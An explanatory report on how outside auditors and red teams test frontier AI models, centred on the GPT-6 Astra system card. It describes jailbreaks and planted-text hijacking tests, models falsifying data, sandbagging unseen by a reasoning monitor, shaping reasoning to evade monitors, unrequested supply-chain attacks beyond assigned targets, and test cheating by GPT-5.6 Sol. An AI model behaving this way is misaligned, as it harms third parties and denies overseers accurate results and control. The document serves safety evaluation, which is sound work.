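# Combining reports from independent auditors and red teams to assess frontier AI risks

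## What outside evaluators do and what a risk profile is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems up to a year behind the state of the art. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release, and several also let outside organisations test them. Outside testers concentrate on severe dangers: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that deceive the people who run them. An organisation usually studies and reports on only one or two of these, so anyone who wants to judge the model as a whole has to combine the separate reports.

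Suppose a reader has five reports on one new model and wants to judge how dangerous it is. Biologists found that it gives sound advice on planning laboratory experiments. A security firm found that it could break into some practice networks but not the hardest ones. A research group found that it can complete, without help, software tasks that take a person several hours. Another group put it in situations that invite deception and saw very little of it. A government team got past the model's refusals after some days of trying.

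Although this example is invented, such arrangements are common. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI coordinated outside tests of long-horizon autonomy, scheming and deception, planning for laboratory work, and offensive cybersecurity.

The five findings cannot be added up into a single score, because they depend on one another. The biologists' finding and the government team's finding need to be read together, because sound laboratory advice matters far more once somebody can get past the model's refusals. The deception result affects how far all the others can be trusted, since a model with a tendency to deceive might also deliberately do badly on a test that could lead to restrictions. None of the findings covers whether a thief could copy the model or how the developer's own staff use it.

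### Risk profiles and threat models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A model's risk profile is the set of harms the model could contribute to, with the likelihood and severity of each under stated conditions of use.

The conditions belong in the definition because one model can have several profiles. A member of the public uses it through a chat window with filters. A business customer may be able to train it further, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists such training on harmful data as one way to weaken a model's safeguards. The paper also lists theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which lets the thief remove the safeguards entirely. A risk estimate made for the chat window is therefore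 of little use for judging a stolen copy.

Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that explains a laboratory technique accurately, but no better than a search engine would, poses little marginal risk.

An evaluator needs a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would come about, to estimate the likelihood of harm from a test score. In an attack on a water company, for example, the attacker might pick the target, find a weakness in its network, write code to exploit it, move through the network to the pumping controls and interfere with them. A high score on writing exploits raises the estimated likelihood of harm a lot if that was the only skill the attacker lacked. The same score raises it much less if the attacker also doesn't know how pumping controls work and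 the model can't help with that.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute was renamed in February 2025, that evaluators cannot translate test results into assessments of risk without detailed threat models. The institute had also found that a model's performance varies greatly across areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not show how much the model would help in another. Developers do not always publish the threat models that readers would need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, gave one developer 10% for its use and publication of threat models because its policy did not explain how the AI model's help would lead to the harm.

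### Evaluators, auditors and red teams

An evaluator is any organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Evaluators can be charities, companies or government bodies.

An auditor is an evaluator that checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. Few evaluators did this when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026. Most measured what models can do, partly because developers had made few claims specific enough to verify. Calling evaluators auditors also suggests more assurance than their tests can provide. UK AISI judged the science too immature for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.

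A red team looks for failures by acting as an attacker or as someone determined to misuse the system. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses the definition of red teaming from a 2023 US executive order: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". An organisation may use red teaming alongside other methods. UK AISI, for example, also runs automated question sets.

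Seven evaluators come up repeatedly in the published record:

- METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own and reviews developers' risk assessments.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests knowledge and skill in biology.
- Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a private firm that tests hacking ability.
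- Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that works on evaluation methods and examines developers' own tests of model behaviour.
- UK AISI covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards.
- US CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, tests for capabilities that affect national security.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named five of the seven as having tested its o3 model before release: METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes.

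### Five kinds of report

Outside evaluators write reports to answer different questions, and a reader who mistakes one kind of report for another will misinterpret the results, whether good or bad. The problem is worst with a null result, where a team looked for a capability or a failure and did not find it.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers help it perform at its best. This help, called elicitation, includes careful prompts, repeated attempts, a large computing budget and a good harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory during the test. Testers often use a version with lowered safeguards because refusals would hide the ability they want to measure, as OpenAI (2026) explained of its outside cyber tests. If testers find a dangerous ability, the model has it in that set-up, but an ordinary user may not be able to reach it. If they don't find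 one, a team with a different harness or a larger budget still might. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example of how much the budget can matter. When UK AISI raised a model's allowance in a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at the top of the range.

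In a safeguard test, the evaluator tries to defeat a model's refusals, filters and monitors. The Google DeepMind work suggests starting with the developer's argument that the safeguards are adequate, identifying the assumptions it rests on, and looking for examples that break them. A successful attack shows that someone with similar skill and time could also get through. For example, UK AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that drew prohibited cyber content from the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A null result shows only that the safeguards held against the attacks this team tried, and a better-funded attacker may still succeed. Neither result shows how much harm the model could enable if its safeguards failed, so a safeguard test needs to be paired with a capability evaluation.

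A propensity test examines what a model tends to do unasked, such as deceiving its user or exceeding its instructions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes one that the company built with Apollo Research to count "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The o3 model took such actions in 13% of cases before special training and in 0.4% after it. A bad finding shows that the tendency exists in at least some situations, but not how often those situations arise in real use. A null result shows that the model behaved well in the situations the testers built, though it may have recognised them as tests.

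Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by giving it reason to think that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in its written reasoning in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. It is therefore unclear how far the good behaviour would carry over to a setting the model believed was real. Methods for propensity tests are also less settled than those for capability and safeguard tests. OpenAI's playbook sets out evidence standards for capability and safeguard claims but explicitly leaves propensity claims unresolved.

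An evaluator may review the developer's own risk argument without running any tests. The developer writes a risk report or a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The reviewer then checks the reasoning from evidence to conclusion for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, classes this work as confirmation and separates it from assessments in which outsiders use their own methods. METR's *Updates* list several examples, including reviews in October and November 2026 of two sections of a risk report that Anthropic had dated August. A bad finding shows that the developer's conclusion does not follow from its evidence, so the risk is unknown but not necessarily high. A null result shows that the argument holds if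 the evidence is sound, but the review can miss mistakes in the original testing.

An assessment of a whole company also covers information security, internal use of unreleased models and how managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue for this breadth because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. An early example is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covers February and March of that year. METR lists it as work done in partnership with developers. A bad finding shows a route to harm that tests of the released model would miss, such as poorly monitored internal agents. A null result shows that the assessors found no serious fault in the practices they examined during that period, and it goes out of date quickly as the company changes its systems. This is the least developed of the five kinds. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit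 outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

### System cards and capability thresholds

Many outside findings first reach the public through a system card, the developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some companies use the older name "model card" for much the same document. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these cards as the main means of disclosing safety evaluations. However, the outside testers' work is summarised by the company they tested. Brundage and colleagues found that cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about method. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own sites, and these are better sources than the card's summary.

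Whether a finding leads to action depends on a separate document, the developer's frontier safety policy. METR's predecessor described the basic components of such policies in September 2023, and the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 made them common among large developers. The policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has promised to act. For example, one company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns whether a model gives a user material "uplift" beyond what public research and existing tools already provide.

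The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual procedure in two stages. The developer first tests whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer applies safeguards, evaluates how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Outside evaluators can contribute capability evaluations at the first stage and safeguard tests at the second, but the developer makes the decision.

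A statement that a model falls below a threshold therefore means only that the developer's own rule does not call for extra measures. It does not establish that the model is harmless, and it may not carry over to another company. Brundage and colleagues observe that organisations differ substantially in what they count as a dangerous capability and often leave the criteria for passing or failing implicit. UK AISI said its longer-term ambition was to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold. If a developer's policy sets no threshold for a harm, it requires no extra measures for that harm, whatever an evaluator finds.

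### From GPT-4 to embedded evaluators

OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The first publicly known outside tests for the dangers of autonomous models were on GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, received early versions of the model and tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In preliminary experiments, the Center found the model ineffective at this, but it could not train the model further for the task. It published an account of its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 17 March 2023. Its evaluation team became independent in December 2023 under the name METR.

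Governments then began testing models too. The British institute began building its team in November 2023 and was soon testing models before release. In the United States, CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

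The latest change is the use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. It followed a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their limits. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, announced in mid-September, as the field's first of this kind. OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers said the access was much narrower than the company had promised. Earlier evaluators tested nearly finished models, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment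 and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, while Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

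## How the testing of one model is divided among evaluators

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical for cyberattack capability under its own safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names five outside evaluators: SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, Apollo Research and Gray Swan, which builds automated tools for attacking AI systems. It also mentions four unnamed private red-teaming firms.

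The table shows how these evaluators divided the work. Most compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. "Not stated" marks a detail that OpenAI left out of the card.

| Evaluator | Hazard | Question asked | Version and safeguards tested | Access and time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology (capability) | Can the model solve virology problems and do computational biology? | Pre-release version and a version trained not to refuse; production filters off | Not stated | 57.8% on a virology test, SecureBio's highest score to date |
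| SecureBio | Biology (safeguards) | Does it refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones? | Version with safeguards on | Not stated | Refused 82.9% of harmful requests; allowed 95.3% of harmless ones |
| Irregular | Cyberattack | Can it find and exploit flaws in real systems and carry out long attacks? | Not stated | Isolated systems without public internet; time not stated | Solved 86 of 226 real-system challenges; Sol solved 34 |
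| UK AISI | Exceeding instructions | Does it attack outside systems when its assigned task is too hard? | Pre-release version; cyber filters off | Full simulation; time not stated | Attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 with clearer limits |
| UK AISI | Evading monitors | Can it work without written reasoning, or control what that reasoning contains? | Not stated | Raw reasoning visible; "limited" time | Much stronger than Sol at both |
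| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Does it covertly falsify or withhold information? | Near-final version; safeguards not stated | Three days, two of them with visible reasoning | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task; Sol did so in 36 of 100 |
| Gray Swan | Hijacking by planted text | Can instructions hidden in a file or web page redirect the model? | Version with safeguards on | 1,810 prepared attacks; time not stated | 8.5% attack success within 15 attempts; 27.0% for Sol |
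| Four unnamed firms | Safeguards | Can an attacker obtain help that OpenAI prohibits? | Model with its safeguards | Test interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request; time not stated | No jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria |

Anthropic also uses different evaluators for different hazards. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported UK AISI's tests in simulated networks alongside five cyber evaluations of its own. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic reported that METR's testing was consistent with the company's own view of how much the models speed up AI research. Readers can't assume that results for one Claude model apply to another. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, so UK AISI's results for Opus 5 could understate what Mythos 5.1 can do.

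### Biology and chemistry

Most biology tests resemble written exams. OpenAI and SecureBio both used a set of 322 virology questions that SecureBio developed with specialists. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Human experts averaged 22.1%, and Astra scored 55.8%. OpenAI treats a score of 31%, roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile, as one sign that a model could help a novice create a known biological threat.

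Refusals make these scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and refuses 10. Its raw score is 50%. OpenAI also calculates an upper bound by counting refusals as correct answers, which gives 60%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which gives 50 out of 90, or about 56%. On the virology questions, OpenAI's adjusted score for Astra was 63.1% and SecureBio's was 57.8%, both far above the expert average, so the choice of method made little difference to the conclusion. On another OpenAI test of laboratory know-how, which had a threshold of 80%, the adjustment raised Astra's score from 63.3% to 90.0%, moving it from below the threshold to above it.

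SecureBio also set longer tasks on a computer, one of which was to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. The version of Astra trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol.

High scores on these tests show that a model can give expert-level advice about laboratory problems, but not that a novice could follow the advice in a lab. OpenAI believes that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, and accepts that studies of people doing laboratory work may change its conclusion about Astra. SecureBio ran into the same difficulty with a test of evading biosecurity screening. One of Astra's answers was the first to earn full marks, but SecureBio's experts had doubts about its efficiency and reliability and could not say whether it would work in practice.

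OpenAI has four further tests for its Critical level in biology, which covers helping experts create new threats. The model has to predict experimental results, such as how a mutation changes what a protein does. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. However, OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Surveying different experts might have produced lower thresholds.

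OpenAI also uses the biology results to judge chemical capability, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. The card lists no outside capability test specific to chemistry.

### Cyberattack

Cyber tests usually have a clear criterion for passing. The tester hides a "flag", a secret string of characters, in a computer system, and the model has to break in to read it. In ExploitGym, a public set of 869 challenges that OpenAI ran, the model receives a piece of software and a description of a known flaw. It passes if it turns the flaw into a working attack and retrieves the flag. A second AI model checks that the first used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut.

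Irregular's FrontierCyber tests whether the model can discover flaws in real software and hardware as well as exploit them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra improved most over Sol on this test. Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

Other tests cover a whole attack from entry to final goal. UK AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work through step by step. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a 32-step range modelled on an intrusion into a company. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Like every earlier model, it failed to complete a second range, which simulates an industrial control system. These ranges lack some of the defences of a real network, so completing one doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended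 company.

The number of attempts affects what a score means. On Irregular's test of long attacks, Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and the second to one who has a single chance.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" group. OpenAI's own experts then supervised Astra as it attacked a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it no technical guidance but allowed it up to 64 helper agents. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It defeated the hardened operating system within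 12 hours.

The Critical rating depends on what a model can do against hardened systems. A reader with only Irregular's results might therefore have rated Astra lower than OpenAI did. Part of the difference may come from the tools and computing budget each team used.

### Autonomy and AI research

METR's best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon. METR first finds out how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A simple form of the curve is

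P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β controls how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take a person four hours. It may do worse on ordinary work of the same length, where goals are often vague and nobody can score the result automatically.

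Evaluators test a model's AI research skills for signs that it could speed up the development of its successors. OpenAI gave Astra 41 bugs from the company's own experiments, all of them bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. In another test, the model gets one graphics processor and tries to shorten the training of a small language model. Its score is the fraction of the original training time it saves, so cutting a 100-minute run to 40 minutes earns 0.6. The best human solution scores 0.72.

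OpenAI concluded that Astra was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The company acknowledges that good results on a small training run wouldn't show that a model could design and manage a frontier-scale run. Poor results would be more informative, because a model that can't improve a small run is unlikely to manage a large one.

No outside evaluator appears in this part of the Astra card. Several of the tests use OpenAI's internal experiments and hardware, so they would be difficult for an outsider to repeat. METR's work on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives readers an outside check on Anthropic's judgement about AI research, but the Astra card has no equivalent check on OpenAI's judgement.

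### Deception and sabotage

In a typical deception test, the evaluator invents a situation in which the model could gain something by misleading people, runs it many times and counts how often the model does so. Apollo built six such situations for Astra. In one, Astra assisted with simulated research on AI welfare and could falsify data labels. It did so in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs.

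Apollo concluded that, despite these low rates, its results did not provide substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, and the evaluators had only three days.

UK AISI obtained a result on Astra that no other evaluator reported. It placed the model in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests, in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other programs depend on), although nobody had asked it to attack anything beyond the assigned target. Other AI models simulated all the tools and outside systems, so the attacks could not reach real software.

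UK AISI published its own account on 28 September and concluded that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block prohibited hacking, were off during the test. The result therefore describes the model without one of the main protections in the released product.

OpenAI's card reports such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out access more explicitly. Anyone quoting a rate for this behaviour should therefore say what the model had been told.

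It is also unclear whether Astra believed the situation was real. Its reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a simulation and sometimes identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside systems only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. However, UK AISI pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits.

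In a similar test by OpenAI, Astra looked better behaved than Sol, the reverse of UK AISI's result. OpenAI gave both models some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted easier targets in the surrounding systems, which the models had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted substantial attacks on these targets in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

The two results can both be right because the tests used different kinds of forbidden targets. OpenAI's were part of the test's own infrastructure, while UK AISI's were open-source projects on a simulated internet. A model could learn to leave one kind alone without learning to do the same for the other. Without UK AISI's test, the available results would have suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to stay within its limits.

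UK AISI also measured abilities that could help a model hide misbehaviour from people who monitor its written reasoning. Without written reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on maths problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra could use these abilities to escape detection.

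OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would underperform unasked. It does mean that if Astra ever chose to underperform on a capability test, the low score might look genuine.

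### Safeguard robustness

A basic safeguard test, which SecureBio used for biology, has two lists of requests, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Both lists are necessary because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it also allowed fewer of the harmless ones, 95.3% compared with 99%.

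Gray Swan tested whether text planted in a file or web page could take control of an agent and make it steal data, destroy files or move money. For Astra, it estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts at a scenario. This chance would normally be lower with fewer attempts, so it can't be compared directly with a success rate for single attacks.

The four unnamed firms looked for jailbreaks that would unlock prohibited help. OpenAI first checked how much prohibited behaviour each attack unlocked. If an attack unlocked any, OpenAI then checked whether the model still performed well, because a jailbreak that badly weakens the model is less useful to an attacker. For cyber attacks, this second check used ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in a browser's code engine.

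None of the firms' jailbreaks met OpenAI's criteria. But automated searches by OpenAI's internal teams found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing attacks, and the company added defences in response. These teams could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of their automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. It's unclear from the card whether the outside firms tested before or after the new defences were added. The outside firms' failure is evidence that skilled attackers with the same level of access would struggle to find a serious jailbreak.

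### Who decides what an evaluator tests

The developer partly determines what every evaluator can test, because it chooses which version of the model to provide, when, for how long and with what information. Apollo, for example, had never had access to Sol's written reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's rate of evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

Evaluators usually choose the questions. Irregular brought three sets of its own challenges, and SecureBio decided which biology requests the model should refuse. UK AISI designed its test for supply-chain attacks after models had attempted them on real open-source projects. At least one attempt took place during the institute's own testing in July. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the institute said that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and that it also disables developers'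 cyber classifiers. An evaluator that can design its own tests can respond quickly to such discoveries.

Jailbreak testing gives the developer more control. The four firms tested the model against OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI decided which attacks were serious. Dangerous help that the policies allowed would not have counted as a jailbreak.

Governments influence what gets tested by setting their institutes' remits, whether or not the law requires developers to commission tests. UK AISI has a broader remit than US CAISI, so it could study Astra's behaviour as well as its skills. Both institutes still depend on developers for access to models before release.

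Specialisation makes the individual tests better. Writing the virology questions required virologists, and checking an attack on a cloud database requires people who can recognise a new flaw and report it safely. An organisation that has built such a test can reuse it on each new model and track how the results change. Developers also share some of these tests. Irregular used CyScenarioBench, the test of long attacks, on Astra, and Anthropic ran it on Claude Opus 5.

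The drawback of this division is that evaluators rarely check one another's work. In the Astra card, SecureBio was the only outside group listed for biological capability, and Irregular the only one for cyber capability. If either had made a mistake, the card had no second outside result that could have revealed it. Apollo and UK AISI both tested for deception, but they used different situations and counted different behaviour.

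Testing was divided differently for earlier models. Outside evaluators tested GPT-5 for four hazards in 2025, and the Astra card reports outside work on all of them except long-horizon autonomy. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed Irregular, US CAISI and UK AISI as outside evaluators of cyber capability. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in that field, but its card lists only one outside cyber evaluator. Government institutes may have tested Astra's cyber capability without being listed, but the card contains less outside evidence on this hazard than the GPT-5.5 card did.

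## Making separate reports comparable

Three outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5's cyberattack capabilities, but the reported figures are rarely comparable, which makes it hard to check one result against another. For example, OpenAI and UK AISI both call their tests cyber ranges, but OpenAI reported a 93% pass rate on 15 simulated networks, while UK AISI reported one success in ten attempts on a simulated company network.

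Different scoring rules account for much of the gap. OpenAI let GPT-5.5 attempt each network 16 times and awarded a pass if any attempt succeeded, while UK AISI's figure is the share of attempts that succeeded. Under OpenAI's rule, GPT-5.5 would have passed UK AISI's company network and failed its industrial one, for a pass rate of 50%. Differences in difficulty probably account for the rest. UK AISI estimated that its company network would take an expert 20 hours, while the simplest of OpenAI's networks requires little more than using valid accounts and gaining extra privileges.

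Before comparing two scores, a reader has to check whether the reports match on the claim tested, the model version, the safeguards, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the validity checks. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asked evaluators to report these details as far as security and confidentiality allow.

### Claim, version and safeguards

OpenAI's playbook distinguishes three claims a test might support, each of which needs its own set-up. To show what a model can do at its best, the evaluator should use the strongest tools and budget that a capable user would plausibly have. To show that one model outperforms another, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, even if one of the models would do better with a tailored set-up. To show that safeguards hold, the evaluator should attack with the strength and budget a real attacker would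 have, because a weak attack makes the safeguards look stronger than they are and an unrealistically large budget exaggerates the danger.

Scores also depend on which tasks were tested. On Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-5.5 succeeded 98% of the time at simulated network attacks, 92% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 54% at evading detection. On Irregular's longer attack scenarios, it averaged 26%. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* says models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Someone could therefore cite Irregular for a GPT-5.5 "cyber score" of either 98% or 26%.

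A model's name does not identify which version an evaluator tested. After publishing its first results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

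Readers comparing reports need to know whether the model refused requests as well as whether its filters were off, because developers also train refusals into the model itself. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's biology filters, but the model still refused so many requests in one set of tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions.

### Harness and budget

The choice of harness can determine whether a capability appears. A long task may produce more text than a model can take in at once. Some harnesses use compaction, which replaces older text with a summary so that the model can continue. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges with compaction, OpenAI found, so an evaluator whose harness lacked it would have underestimated the model.

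OpenAI now asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own software for coding agents. It also suggests using the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. This removes one source of difference between scores, but the comparison could still favour OpenAI because another developer's model may work better in other software.

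Budget can matter as much as the harness. The gain of up to 59% that UK AISI measured with a tenfold larger budget comes from one kind of task, and the effect varies widely between tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public tests with far more tokens than usual. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On difficult medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. Readers therefore can't apply a standard correction to a low-budget score.

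A reader can, however, check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here B is the largest budget tested, y is the score in per cent, and g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 61% with 50 million. Dividing the one-point gain by 0.301 gives a g of about 3.3. The researchers treat a g below one as levelling off. By that measure, all ten models they examined on UK AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because the model might start improving again in a better harness.

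OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker who can keep trying would spend about $1,000 per success. That may be cheap for a criminal group, even though the success rate looks low. On Irregular's longer scenarios, GPT-5.4 cost 2.7 times as much per success as GPT-5.5.

### Attempts and scoring

Evaluators write "pass@1" for the average success rate of a single attempt and "pass@5" for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same chance p of succeeding, a reader could convert one into the other:

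pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5 show why this doesn't work in practice. The model had a pass@1 of 66.7% on expert-level hacking tasks. The formula predicts a pass@5 of 99.6% from that, but the measured figure was 90.5%. Extra attempts help less than the formula implies because a model may solve some tasks every time and others never. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third.

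The choice between these measures can change which model ranks first. On UK AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 of any model the institute had tested but the second-highest pass@1. The margins of error were 13 and 16 points, so neither ranking is secure.

Small numbers of attempts also make cyber range results hard to compare. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts on UK AISI's company network, and AISI later reported three in ten. The version or set-up may have changed, but chance could also explain the difference. If the true success rate were 20%, ten attempts would produce at most one success about 38% of the time and three or more about 32% of the time.

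Feedback during the test also affects scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam. The extra submissions added 25.2 points when the models got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so tests with feedback are reasonable for cyber risks. They are less realistic for a novice with a biology question who has no way to check the answer.

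### Validity checks

OpenAI's playbook lists five problems that can distort a score. Cheating, which OpenAI calls reward hacking, raises the score, as does contamination, where the answers were in the training data or the model can look them up. Refusals, sandbagging and broken tasks usually lower it, although a broken task can also raise the score by exposing a shortcut.

METR's time horizon estimates show how much cheating can affect results. METR runs each task six times, flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and has several people review them. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating.

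The problem was worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same basic harness. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR arrived at three estimates of Sol's 50% time horizon:

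| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

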